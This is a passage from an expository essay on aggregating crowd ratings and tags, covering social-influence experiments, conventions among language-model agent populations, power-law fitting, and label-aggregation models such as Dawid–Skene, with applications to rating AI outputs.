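Many websites show everyone the votes so far, though they don't pay people to match them. The best-known test of how this affects people's choices is the Music Lab experiment, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw no information about other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", each showing its own download counts, starting from zero.

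The eight worlds produced different hits. The songs most popular among visitors who saw no download counts rarely did badly in any world, and the least popular rarely did well, but a song in between could finish almost anywhere. When the site listed songs in order of downloads, which made the counts more prominent, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

In the Grouping Game, by contrast, large groups became more alike, probably because players met one partner at a time. An odd early label reached only a few people, while the common ones were occurring independently across the group. In Music Lab, every later visitor to a world could see its early downloads. A public total can therefore give a few early choices a lasting influence, as in the Pólya urn, and a crowd's size offers much less protection against odd early choices when all its members see the same first votes.

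Muchnik, Aral and Taylor measured the influence of a single vote in a 2013 study of a news discussion site. From more than 100,000 new comments, they randomly selected some to receive an artificial upvote or downvote and left the rest alone. An artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised the final score by 25% on average. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect on the score because other readers tended to correct them with upvotes.

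The comments were equally good on average before the artificial votes, so the extra 25% didn't reflect quality. A public thumbs-up count beside a chatbot's answer could probably inflate ratings similarly, although nobody in this study rated AI outputs. A site can avoid this inflation by hiding the count until the reader has voted.

### How many independent raters are in the crowd?

The effective number of independent raters shows how much a crowd's ratings are worth when its members influence each other or share a background.

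Suppose each rating varies around the wider population's average with variance σ², and any two raters in the crowd have a correlation of ρ, because they saw the same early votes, say, or came from the same forum. The average of *n* ratings then has a variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. If the ratings were independent, the average of *m* of them would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that would be just as informative:

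effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, 100 raters are equivalent to 100/10.9, or about nine, independent raters. If the crowd is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, the margin of error grows from about 10 percentage points to about 32. Adding raters would barely help, since 1,000 raters with the same correlation are equivalent to 9.9 independent ones, and the limit for any number of raters is 1/ρ, which is 10. Twenty independent raters would give a more precise estimate than the 1,000 correlated ones.

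Detecting this correlation requires separate crowds, like the worlds in Music Lab. In a single crowd's ratings of one output, a shared lean caused by an early vote looks the same as ordinary agreement. But if the averages of separate crowds differ by more than chance would produce among independent raters, something within each crowd is making its members' ratings more alike.

### Naming games among language models

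It is easy to run many copies of a language model as raters and let them see each other's answers. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested whether such copies, or agents, develop conventions as people do. They had 24 agents of the same model play a naming game with ten letters. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent received a description of its last five rounds that didn't mention a wider group.

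Populations of all four models tested settled on a single letter, in three cases by about the fifteenth round. Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had picked them equally often at the start. In a two-letter game, for example, agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time in their first round. This rose to 56.3% by the third round because agents responded differently to histories that were identical except that Q and M were swapped. Testing one agent with no history would therefore not have revealed the preference.

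Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models they questioned all took the game to have a single opponent, and that a memorised script wouldn't explain why different models favour different letters. The reply is more convincing about which letter wins than about why the agents agree at all. Agents nearly always repeated their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. They could have learned both habits from training data, as Flint Ashery and colleagues partly concede, and together these habits do much to produce agreement.

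Larger populations of agents, like larger groups of people, give more repeatable results. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely each model was to choose each of two words after every possible history. They then used those probabilities to simulate populations of many sizes. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

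The choice that populations repeatedly made wasn't always the one that agents preferred individually. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more leaned towards "gay". Different models also settled on different words. Populations of Qwen and Phi agents chose "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama populations chose "his", although the four models' individual preferences were nearly the same. Even many runs with one model wouldn't be enough to predict another model's choice.

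A population that mixes models tends to settle on the strongest model's choice. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) combined large, medium and small models from the same family in equal numbers and gave each its own meaningless five-letter label. The prompt didn't mention a reward or a goal of agreement. In all seven families, the population most often adopted the strongest model's label. When only two models competed, the larger one won 67% to 83% of the time in the four families tested. Three models of about the same size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of their games, too close to an even split to show a clear leader.

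Minegishi and colleagues think the stronger models' labels prevailed, even though no label in that experiment was correct, because larger models respond more strongly to whichever label is most common in their memory. This keeps their answers consistent. In a panel of AI raters that see each other's verdicts, the consensus label could therefore mostly reflect the largest model's ratings, even if smaller models outnumber it. This is a guess, because the experiment used equal numbers of each model.

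Organised minorities can also overturn conventions among language models, but the size of minority needed varies far more than in the laboratory games with people. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiments, it ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which letter the minority was promoting. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a run in which six of 24 agents, the same 25% as in the games with people, completely replaced an established convention within 162 interactions.

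The minority's position in the network matters as well as its size. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents on a network where a few agents had many more contacts than the rest. A median of 3% was enough to overturn the convention if the committed agents held the best-connected positions. They needed 16% in random positions and 35% in the least connected ones.

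These thresholds shouldn't be applied to human raters. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulation with language models an emerging but still unreliable method, because the agents' behaviour is inconsistent and biased. The figures are more useful for panels of AI raters, but a developer would still need to measure the threshold again for each new model and each way of connecting the raters.

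## Can a power-law profile test an aggregation method?

If an aggregation method turns raw tags into a summary with a power-law frequency profile, that is very little evidence that the method has worked. Large crowds of free taggers tend to produce a profile close to a power law, but a crowd that knows what it is looking at and a crowd that merely copies can produce the same one. The profile has more modest uses if researchers measure it properly.

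### Where a power law can occur

A power law requires a long list of items with widely varying counts. An open tag vocabulary can provide one because raters can keep adding words, but a fixed scale has too few options. A power law appears as a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, and a two-way vote gives only two points. The 390 "safe" and 110 "unsafe" votes on the painkiller reply fit a power law perfectly, but so would any other split, because a straight line runs through any two points. A five-point scale gives five points, which is still far too few to show a tail.

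The number of ratings per rater can follow a power law whatever the scale. In *The Accelerating Growth of Online tagging Systems*, Wu (2011) counted the tags that 77,917 Flickr users and 5,147 Delicious users added each day. A few users did much of the tagging and most did very little, with the number of users who added *f* tags falling roughly as *f* to the power −1.41 on Flickr and −1.58 on Delicious.

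Ratings per item can be just as uneven when raters choose what to rate. *Collaborative thesaurus tagging the Wikipedia way* (Voss, 2006) reports a power law for the number of authors per Wikipedia article, the closest parallel in that paper. In a paid project that buys three ratings for every output, the profile of ratings per item is flat and reflects only the budget.

### Fitting the curve

Many researchers plot the counts on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. Voss did this for the 25 most used tags on several sites and got rank exponents of 0.35 for Flickr, 0.46 for Delicious and 0.96 for Wikipedia's categories. Wikipedia had 91,502 categories at the time, so its exponent was estimated from a tiny part of the data. Voss recommends using all the data for a closer analysis.

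The straight-line method can also be badly wrong with complete data. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. A line fitted to the histogram gave 1.5, with a stated error of only 0.1, which would not have alerted a researcher to the mistake. A line fitted to the ranked counts gave a closer estimate of 2.57. Maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, gave 2.49. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also found straight-line fits unreliable in a similar experiment.

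For whole numbers such as tag counts, a good approximation to the maximum-likelihood exponent is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln( xᵢ / (x_min − ½) )

Here x_min is the smallest count included in the fit, the xᵢ are the counts at or above it, and *n* is the number of those counts. Suppose five tags have 6, 8, 11, 20 and 60 uses, and x_min is 6. The five logarithms are 0.09, 0.37, 0.69, 1.29 and 2.39, and their sum is 4.84. The exponent is therefore 1 + 5/4.84, or about 2.03.

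The standard error of the exponent is roughly (α − 1)/√n, which is 0.46 in this example. Here *n* is the number of different tags, not the number of times people used them, so it would still be five if another hundred people typed the same five words. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 data points for a reliable exponent.

This α describes how many tags have a given number of uses, whereas Voss's exponents describe how the number of uses falls with rank. A rank exponent of *b* corresponds to an α of 1 + 1/*b*. Under Zipf's law, where *b* is 1 and the second most used tag has half as many uses as the first, α is 2.

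Real data seldom follow a power law all the way down to the rarest items, so the fit needs a lower cutoff, x_min. A cutoff that is too low biases the exponent by including data that don't follow the power law, while one that is too high discards data that do. Clauset and colleagues try each possible cutoff, fit the exponent above it, and compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap, at any count *x*, between the share of tags with at least *x* uses and the share that the fitted curve predicts. They keep the cutoff with the smallest distance. In their tests, the procedure found the right cutoff when about 1,000 data points lay above it. Each data point here is a distinct tag, and most single images will never attract that many.

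### Is it a power law at all?

A best-fitting power law exists for any data, so the next step is to check whether it is plausible. Clauset and colleagues generate artificial data sets from the fitted curve, fit a new power law to each, and count how many lie further from their fitted curves than the real data do from the original. They reject the power law if 10% or fewer do. About 2,500 artificial sets give that percentage to within about one percentage point.

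Passing this test is weak evidence when data are scarce. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 values from a power law, an exponential distribution and a lognormal distribution (one where the logarithms of the values form a bell curve). All three looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, and on average the test rejected none of them.

It therefore helps to compare the power law with a rival, such as the lognormal. For each data point, a likelihood-ratio test subtracts the logarithm of its probability under the fitted lognormal from the logarithm of its probability under the fitted power law, then adds up the differences. A positive total favours the power law and a negative one the lognormal. If the total is so close to zero that chance could explain its sign, the test is inconclusive. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) warns that no single method solves this problem,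 because several distributions can look like power laws over part of their range.

Wagner and colleagues ran such comparisons on the tags of 200 Twitter users. The power law fitted significantly better than an exponential for all the heavily tagged users and most of the moderately tagged ones, so these profiles had long tails. But the power law did not fit significantly better or worse than a lognormal.

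For many purposes, the difference between the two curves hardly matters. Voss, citing a review by Mitzenmacher, says they can sometimes be used interchangeably. The difference matters when someone extrapolates beyond the data, for instance to predict how often a tag with a million uses will occur, because the curves can diverge enormously there.

### Settling that means nothing

Wagner and colleagues also objected to the two older measures of whether tags have settled. One checks whether each tag's share of the total levels off, but this also happened in their simulation of taggers who picked one of five words at random. Each word's share is typically within about four percentage points of 20% after 100 tags and within about 0.4 points after 10,000, even though chance alone determines which word is in first place.

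The other measure is Halpin and colleagues' Kullback–Leibler divergence. When Wagner and colleagues recomputed it after every ten tags, it fell towards zero almost as fast for random tagging as for real tagging. Halpin and colleagues computed it from month to month, so it could also shrink because people tagged a page less in later months, whether or not they agreed.

Wagner and colleagues' alternative is rank-biased overlap, the score behind their comparison of Delicious, LibraryThing and Twitter. At each depth *d*, it takes the fraction of the top *d* tags that the earlier and later rankings share, and it gives less weight to greater depths:

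overlap score = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × (tags shared by the two top-d lists) / d

With *p* at 0.9, the value they chose, the weights are 0.1 for the first place alone, 0.09 for the top two, 0.081 for the top three, and so on. Suppose two long rankings are identical except that "stereotype" and "racist" have swapped first and second place. The top-one lists share nothing, but all the longer lists contain the same tags, so the score is 1 − 0.1 = 0.90. If the ninth and tenth tags are swapped instead, the score is 0.995. Adding a new word at the top, which moves every other tag down one place, lowers the score to about 0.74.

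This score can handle new words, whereas the divergence needs the same set of words in both counts. Wagner and colleagues also made it penalise ties, on the grounds that raters who find all the tags equally important haven't agreed on a ranking. Two identical lists of four tags score 0.34 if the tags have a clear order, but only 0.17 if the first three are tied. (Even the clear order scores low because the list stops at four.)

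The score is most informative when compared with a baseline. Wagner and colleagues also computed it for random tagging, where it stayed below about 0.2 after thousands of tags, while most real items passed 0.5. But uniform random choice is a weak baseline, because people don't pick words for an image at random. Their simulated users passed 0.6 using background knowledge alone, so a real score of 0.6 is far better than chance but no better than ordinary language would produce.

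### Checking the raw data

A frequency profile can help reveal the effects of a website's design. A kink near the number of tags a site displays, like the one on Delicious, is a good reason to look at the display. Ratings per rater can have kinks too. If a company hands out paid tasks in batches of 50, many raters will stop at 50 or 100.

Copying is much harder to diagnose from one profile. In Bollen and Halpin's experiment, individual websites had Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances from 0.017 to 0.055 without suggestions and from 0.043 to 0.132 with them, so a site with a distance of 0.05 could have come from either group.

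### A synthetic crowd with a planted answer

Researchers can test an aggregation method on an artificial crowd whose correct answer they already know. Realistic frequency profiles are useful because a method that works on five equally common tags may fail on a vocabulary with a long tail of rare tags.

Suppose the vocabulary has 500 tags for the outputs of one image generator. The researcher plants a true ranking in which popularity follows Zipf's law, so the top tag has 14.7% of the total and the top ten have 43%. Simulated raters apply 1,000 tags across many images. For each tag, a rater either copies a random earlier tag or draws one from the planted vocabulary. The researcher varies the share of copying, runs the aggregation method on the results, and counts how many of the planted top ten appear in the method's top ten.

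The table shows what to expect if the method only counts tags. The last column contains rough estimates. A real test would use averages over many simulated crowds instead.

| Share of choices copied | Number of independent tags that would be equally informative | Average uses that trace back to the very first tag | Planted top-ten tags recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1 | about 9 |
| 30% | about 420 | 9 | about 8 |
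| 70% | about 24 | 139 | about 6 |

Even without copying, the method misses about one of the planted top ten, because the tenth and eleventh tags have almost the same planted popularity and chance determines which ranks higher. With 70% copying, the first tag applied and its copies, including copies of copies, average 139 uses. That is nearly as many as the most popular planted tag should have in total, yet there is a 57% chance that the first tag applied comes from outside the planted top ten.

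Copying doesn't change any tag's average share across many simulated crowds, but it makes the share vary more from crowd to crowd, which the averages don't show. The top tag averages 14.7% in all three rows, but its typical deviation from that figure grows from 1.1 points without copying to 7.3 points with 70% copying.

The crowd should also include very active and very inactive raters. If 200 raters' activity follows Zipf's law, the busiest one applies 170 of the 1,000 tags, and the ten busiest apply half. This wouldn't matter if everyone drew words in the same way. But if nobody copies and the busiest rater types "weird" every time, "weird" gets at least 170 uses and beats the planted favourite, which gets about 122. Counting each word only once per rater would avoid this mistake, and the synthetic crowd makes it easy to measure how much the results differ from counting every use.

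The results depend on how realistic the simulation is. Since real tag profiles may be lognormal, it makes sense to repeat the test with a lognormal vocabulary and check that the same method still does best. The planted answer is whatever the simulated raters would say most often if they didn't copy, so the test measures how well a method recovers the crowd's view. Real raters could share a mistaken view, and a method that recovered it exactly would still receive a perfect score.

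### What happens to rare labels

Comparing the profiles before and after aggregation can reveal damage to the tail. Suppose a method tries to remove typing errors by deleting every word used fewer than three times. In the synthetic crowd without copying, the 1,000 tags contain about 260 different words. The rule deletes about 190 of these words, which account for a quarter of the tags. The ten most common words remain, so the recovery score doesn't reflect the loss.

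The profile shows how much of the tail is gone, but not whether the loss is harmful. Some of the rare tags will be misspellings, while others may name a harm that only a few raters recognised. To test for harmful loss, the researcher can plant a rare tag that correctly describes a serious problem and see whether it survives.

For ratings of AI outputs, all these checks are proposals, since the studies behind them dealt with web pages, books and Twitter users.

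### One profile, two crowds

Suppose the members of one crowd know their subject and independently draw words from a vocabulary that follows Zipf's law. Their tag counts have an α of 2. The members of another crowd invent a new word 1% of the time and otherwise copy, which gives an α of 1 + 1/0.99, or 2.01, by the Yule–Simon formula. With 500 tags above the cutoff, the standard error is about 0.045, which is too large to distinguish the two crowds by their fitted exponents. Yet the first crowd's leading word is the one that most people would choose for themselves, while the second crowd's probably leads because it appeared early.

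A frequency profile contains counts but no words, and better statistics would not fix this underlying problem. If a method gave the planted top tag's 147 uses to "cute" and shuffled all the other words, the profile would still match perfectly, but the summary would be nonsense.

A mismatch is equally hard to interpret. Merging "racist", "racism" and "racial bias" makes the top of the profile steeper but may also improve the summary. To judge a method, researchers need evidence from outside the profile, such as a planted answer, expert-checked labels, or tags from a random half of the raters who saw no earlier tags.

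### Methods for raters who rarely rate

The profile of ratings per rater can't prove that a method works, but it can help someone choose one. Many methods give more weight to raters who have been right more often. This becomes unreliable when most raters have rated only one or two things, because a single lucky guess can give a rater a perfect record.

Li, Li and colleagues address this problem in *A Confidence-Aware Approach for Truth Discovery on Long-Tail Data*. Truth discovery means estimating the true answers and each source's reliability together from conflicting claims. The Dawid–Skene model does something similar for categories. In one of their data sets, 38,196 people playing along with a television quiz gave 221,653 answers, an average of about six each, though most gave only a few. Li and colleagues fitted a power law to the number of answers per player, but noted that a lognormal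 could also describe such data.

The obvious fix of deleting occasional contributors can discard a lot of data. Li and colleagues tried it on Wikipedia editors' claims about city populations. Removing editors who had made less than 1% as many claims as the busiest one discarded 21% of the claims and left 12% of the population figures with none.

Their own method keeps everyone but is cautious about short records. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the average or the most common claim, and measures how far each source's claims fall from these answers. The average squared gap estimates the source's error variance. The method then computes a 95% confidence interval for that variance and takes the upper end, which is the worst plausible case. Each source's weight is proportional to one divided by this upper end. Finally, the method recomputes the answers as weighted averages,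 and it can repeat the cycle until they stop changing. Li and colleagues illustrate the weights with four sources:

| Claims made | Estimated error variance | Upper end of the interval | Weight from the estimate alone | Weight from the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 48.4% | 93.9% |
| 200 | 3 | 3.69 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.95 | 48.4% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 118.49 | 1.6% | 0.1% |

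The source with two good claims no longer counts as much as the one with 200. It even gets slightly less weight than a source with 200 poor claims, because two claims are too few to rule out that it is worse.

The method had the lowest error rate on all three numerical data sets that Li and colleagues tested, but its advantage varied. For indoor walking distances estimated by phones, 12.4% of its answers were wrong, compared with 17.8% for the best rival. For facts in biographies, 3.61% were wrong, compared with 3.66% for a plain vote. The biographies had about 138 claims per item and the distances about six, which suggests that careful weighting matters most when each item has few ratings, as most AI outputs do.

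This approach also did well in a separate test in *Open Knowledge Enrichment for Long-tail Entities* (2020), which used facts about little-known subjects. Li and colleagues' method came second only to the paper's own, which borrows the idea of using confidence intervals. Two older truth-discovery methods did worse than majority voting, so a more elaborate method isn't always better.

Li and colleagues assume that sources don't copy each other. If several sources copy the same wrong claim, it can become the method's provisional answer, and the copiers will then look accurate. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), a comparison of twelve methods, shows that some of them can make wrong decisions or random guesses when sources copy. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes a method called Apollo-social that accounts for such dependence between sources.

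Li and colleagues also assume that a source's errors average out to zero and that each item has one true answer. The second assumption holds for city populations and hallway lengths but may not hold for judgments of harm. In the painkiller example, raters who know about the tablet often call the reply "unsafe" while the majority says "safe". If the method takes the majority's answer as the provisional truth, it counts each of these dissents as an error and reduces that rater's weight on every other output too.

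## How do several ratings of one output become one label?

Majority vote gives every rater the same weight and picks the answer with the most votes. The classic argument for it is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that all raters have the same chance of being right, and that one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, a larger crowd is more likely to choose correctly if each rater's chance of being right is above one half, and less likely if it is below.

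| Raters | Majority is right if each rater is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each rater is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If the two drugs do interact, only 22% of raters are right, so the painkiller example belongs in the right-hand column. The assumption that raters are equally accurate is also unrealistic. *Aggregation Methods*, a guide from the crowdsourcing company Toloka, lists it as a limitation of majority vote because workers on such platforms differ so much.

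Middle options can cause ties. If two raters choose "safe", two choose "unsafe" and one chooses "needs caution", the majority label depends on whether "needs caution" counts as safe or unsafe.

### Giving better raters more weight

Suppose rater A labels 95% of replies correctly, while raters B and C each label 60% correctly. If A marks a reply unsafe and B and C mark it safe, majority vote labels it safe.

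If the reply is unsafe, A is right and the other two are both wrong, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.152. If the reply is safe, the probability of the same three ratings is 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.018. When safe and unsafe replies are equally common, the probability that this one is unsafe is therefore

0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018) = 89%

This is equivalent to a vote in which a rater with accuracy *p* has a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A has a weight of 2.94 and the others have 0.41 each, so it would take eight raters like B to outvote A.

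The result also depends on how common unsafe replies are. If only one reply in ten is unsafe, the same three ratings give a 48% probability that this reply is unsafe, and the label changes to "safe".

A single accuracy figure can hide the kind of mistakes a rater makes. A confusion matrix records them separately, with one row for each true category and one column for each possible rating. Here are the "unsafe" columns for two invented raters:

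| | Strict rater says "unsafe" | Lenient rater says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Reply is really unsafe | 98% | 60% |
| Reply is really safe | 20% | 1% |

When the lenient rater says "unsafe", the odds that the reply is unsafe rise 60-fold, because this rater almost never raises a false alarm. The strict rater's "unsafe" raises the odds only about fivefold. But the strict rater's "safe" is much better evidence than the lenient rater's, because the strict rater misses few unsafe replies.

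### Learning the error rates without an answer key

In most projects, nobody knows the raters' error rates in advance. The Dawid–Skene model, which dates from 1979, estimates a confusion matrix for every rater from the ratings alone. It looks for the values that make the observed ratings most probable, as measured by the likelihood:

likelihood = Πᵢ Σ_c μ_c Πᵣ πᵣ[c, yᵢᵣ]

Here μ_c is the share of outputs that belong to category *c*, and πᵣ[c, yᵢᵣ] is the probability that rater *r* gives output *i* the rating yᵢᵣ if its true category is *c*. For each output, the formula multiplies these probabilities across raters, as in the calculation for A, B and C, and sums the results over the possible true categories. It then multiplies these sums across outputs.

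Finding the best values looks circular. With the true categories, we could count each rater's mistakes, and with the error rates, we could work out the probable categories. The expectation–maximisation algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

- The expectation step uses the current error rates to calculate the probability of each category for each output.
- The maximisation step recalculates the error rates and category shares from those probabilities. A reply that is 89% likely to be unsafe counts as 0.89 of an unsafe reply and 0.11 of a safe one.

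The steps repeat until the likelihood stops rising. The starting guess matters because the algorithm can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) starts from majority-vote labels and the assumption that every rater is nearly perfect.

The information about accuracy comes from how often raters agree with each other. Suppose A, B and C rate thousands of replies, half of them unsafe, and each rater is equally accurate on both kinds. If their mistakes are independent, A matches B on 59% of replies and C on 59%, while B and C match each other on only 52%. For any two raters with accuracies *a* and *b*,

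2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The left-hand side is 0.18 for A and B, 0.18 for A and C, and 0.04 for B and C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.81, so A's accuracy is 95%. The same method gives 60% for B and C. (An accuracy of 5% for A and 40% for the others would fit equally well, because reversing every rating leaves the agreement unchanged. Starting from majority vote steers the algorithm towards the more sensible answer.)

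Expectation–maximisation increases A's weight gradually. A agrees with the majority-vote labels 83% of the time, while B and C each agree 76% of the time. This difference gives A slightly more weight, which changes the probable categories and widens the difference further. With the final weights, the model's label matches A's on every reply, and 95% of its labels are correct, compared with 82% for majority vote.

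### When raters share mistakes

*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023) calls this use of peer agreement a "popularity contest for labels". The method fails when raters agree for reasons other than being right.

Suppose B and C are still right 60% of the time, but they learned about drug safety from the same outdated leaflet and now agree on 90% of replies. A hasn't changed. The equations now give a very different answer:

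| | B and C err independently | B and C share mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between B and C | 52% | 90% |
| Estimated accuracy of A (really 95%) | 95% | 60% |
| Estimated accuracy of B and C (really 60%) | 60% | 95% |
| Correct labels from majority vote | 82% | 64.5% |
| Correct labels from the model | 95% | 64.5% |

The model estimates that the non-experts are accurate and the expert is not. It gives every reply the same label as majority vote would, but with far more confidence. When A says "unsafe" and the others say "safe", the model assigns a 0.5% probability to the reply being unsafe, but the true probability is 92%. More replies wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of the misleading agreement more precise. Shared influences also reduce the effective number of raters, but the bigger problem here is that the model treats the agreement they cause as evidence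 of skill.

This could easily happen in panels of AI raters, because models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) combines the labels of eleven language models by majority vote, then measures each model's skill by how often it matches the majority label. A model that was right when the other ten were wrong would receive a lower skill score as a result.

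In *DGN*, Zhu tries to detect groups of raters who agree with each other but corrupt the majority vote. The method builds a network whose links represent disagreement between raters, and treats raters central to it as unreliable. This could expose a small clique that disagrees with most of a large crowd. In the three-rater example, however, A disagrees with the others most often, so the method would still treat A as the least reliable.

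A more dependable remedy is to include some replies whose correct labels are known. Out of 100 such replies, A would get about 95 right and B and C about 60 each, which is enough to undo the swap. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) presents Dawid–Skene as an approximation to this approach. Both use the same formula to combine votes, but Dawid–Skene has to estimate each rater's errors without knowing the true answers. Braylan and colleagues cite work arguing that known answers are essential when raters are systematically biased or generally unreliable.

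Majority vote isn't a safe fallback either. According to the same paper's lay summary, it can preserve or amplify biases that many raters share, such as biases towards text that mentions a particular group, especially when each item has few ratings.

### Hard questions, careless raters and short records

Dawid–Skene gives a rater the same error rates on every output in a category. GLAD adds difficulty. The name stands for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties", and *Online Label Aggregation* (2018) notes that it was designed for two-way labels. In GLAD, the probability that a rater is right is

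1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when an output's easiness is 1, and only 55% of the time when it is 0.1. For a rater with an ability of 4, those figures are 98% and 60%. Even good raters are close to guessing on hard outputs, so being in the minority on one barely lowers a rater's estimated ability. But GLAD infers difficulty from disagreement, and raters may also disagree because they have different values. GLAD would estimate that such a question is hard even if everyone found it easy to answer.

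MACE, a 2013 model, is designed for raters who sometimes spam, meaning that they pick a label from personal habit without regard to the output. It assumes that they otherwise give the correct label. If a rater spams 30% of the time and always clicks "safe" when doing so, their "unsafe" is conclusive, while their "safe" is weak evidence. A rater like Ben, who marked everything "safe" without reading it, has no influence on the result. Dawid–Skene can also identify Ben's votes as uninformative, but it needs more data because it estimates more numbers for each rater. With 20 categories, it estimates 380 per rater, compared with 20 for MACE.

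Few projects have enough ratings per person to estimate 380 numbers, and even two can be difficult. If a rater has judged 100 replies and only five were unsafe, the estimate of how often that rater catches unsafe replies depends on those five. If the true rate is 80%, the standard error is 18 percentage points. *Let the Prototype Guide You* says individual confusion matrices work poorly when each person gives few ratings or the categories are unbalanced. It also argues that a single matrix can't capture how a rater behaves when tasks are extremely hard.

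Bayesian versions reduce the problem through partial pooling, which pulls each rater's estimated accuracy towards the crowd's average, most strongly for raters with short records. Suppose the average is 80% and the model gives it the weight of 20 ratings. A newcomer who is right twice out of two gets an estimate of (2 + 16)/(2 + 20), or 82%, rather than 100%. A rater who is right 190 times out of 200 gets 94%, close to the raw 95%. Li and colleagues' method for occasional contributors is harsher because it scores a short record by its worst plausible case.

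With very little data, pooling gives all raters roughly the same weight, so the result is close to majority vote. Braylan and colleagues recommend testing any aggregation method for this behaviour, among others, before relying on it.

All these models use only the ratings. In *CROWDLAB*, written for users of their company's software, Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022) add a classifier that reads the output itself. CROWDLAB takes a weighted average of the classifier's prediction and the raters' labels, with one trust weight for each rater and one for the classifier.

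As a simplified example, suppose all the weights are equal, the classifier gives a reply a 20% chance of being unsafe, and the method counts each "unsafe" rating as a 90% chance. With one such rating, the average is 55%. With nine, it is 83%, so the classifier matters most for outputs with few ratings. Goh and colleagues tested the method on photographs in ten everyday categories and report more accurate labels than those from majority vote, GLAD or Dawid–Skene. These are the developers' own results, and photographs of cats and trucks have clear answers. Goh and colleagues also found that training the classifier on majority-vote labels works well. But if a crowd shares a misconception about a type of reply, a classifier trained this way will probably learn it and push the average further towards the wrong label.

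In *Towards a Foundation Model for Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use synthetic crowds to train a single model, CrowdFM, that turns ratings into labels without being refitted to each data set. They report that on 22 real benchmarks it matched or beat methods fitted to each data set.

### Merging free tags

These methods need categories that several raters can share. Braylan and colleagues point out that exact matches become rare when people write their own words. Someone therefore has to merge the tags before anyone can count them.

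Merging by spelling is fairly safe. Software can ignore capital letters, correct typing errors and combine "sexist" with "sexism". Merging by meaning usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups the texts with similar numbers. The results need checking, because opposites such as "harmful" and "harmless" can also get similar numbers when people use them in similar sentences.

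*GRACE* (2026), a test of AI reasoning, shows how much this step can compress. A language model wrote about 30,000 descriptions of errors in AI systems' reasoning. Software grouped 86% of them into 138 clusters and left out the rest. The researchers then mapped the clusters to a few broad categories, and at least seven of the 20 largest went into one called "Confusion". Each cluster needed at least 50 descriptions, so a type of error that appeared fewer than 50 times could not form its own cluster.

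Merging can also create agreement that wasn't there. Suppose 20 people each give one tag to a generated image of a hospital ward. Five write "sexist", three "sexism", four "stereotype", one "stereotyped", four "racist" and three "creepy".

| Merging rule | Leading label | Chance that two of the raters match |
|---|---|---|
| None | "sexist", 5 of 20 | 15% |
| Same root word | "sexist/sexism", 8 of 20 | 25% |
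| Similar meaning | "bias", 17 of 20 | 73% |

Nobody wrote "bias", and the raters who wrote "sexist" may have objected to something different from those who wrote "racist". If an editor combined only "stereotype" and "racist", "racial stereotype" would win by nine votes to eight. If the editor combined "stereotype" with "sexist" instead, that group would win by 13 to four.

Comparing the new agreement with chance can expose the problem. If people used these words in the same proportions for every image from this generator, two raters looking at different images would match about 75% of the time under the broadest rule, so the 73% agreement would be no evidence that the raters had noticed the same thing.

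Braylan and colleagues avoid hard boundaries by measuring the distance between labels and giving partial credit for near matches. This still leaves an editorial decision, because someone has to choose the distance measure. Whichever method a project uses, it should keep the original tags, because later users can pool labels but can't recover distinctions lost in merging. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark based on long-running conversations, releases even its smallest categories separately for this reason.

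### Does the extra modelling help?

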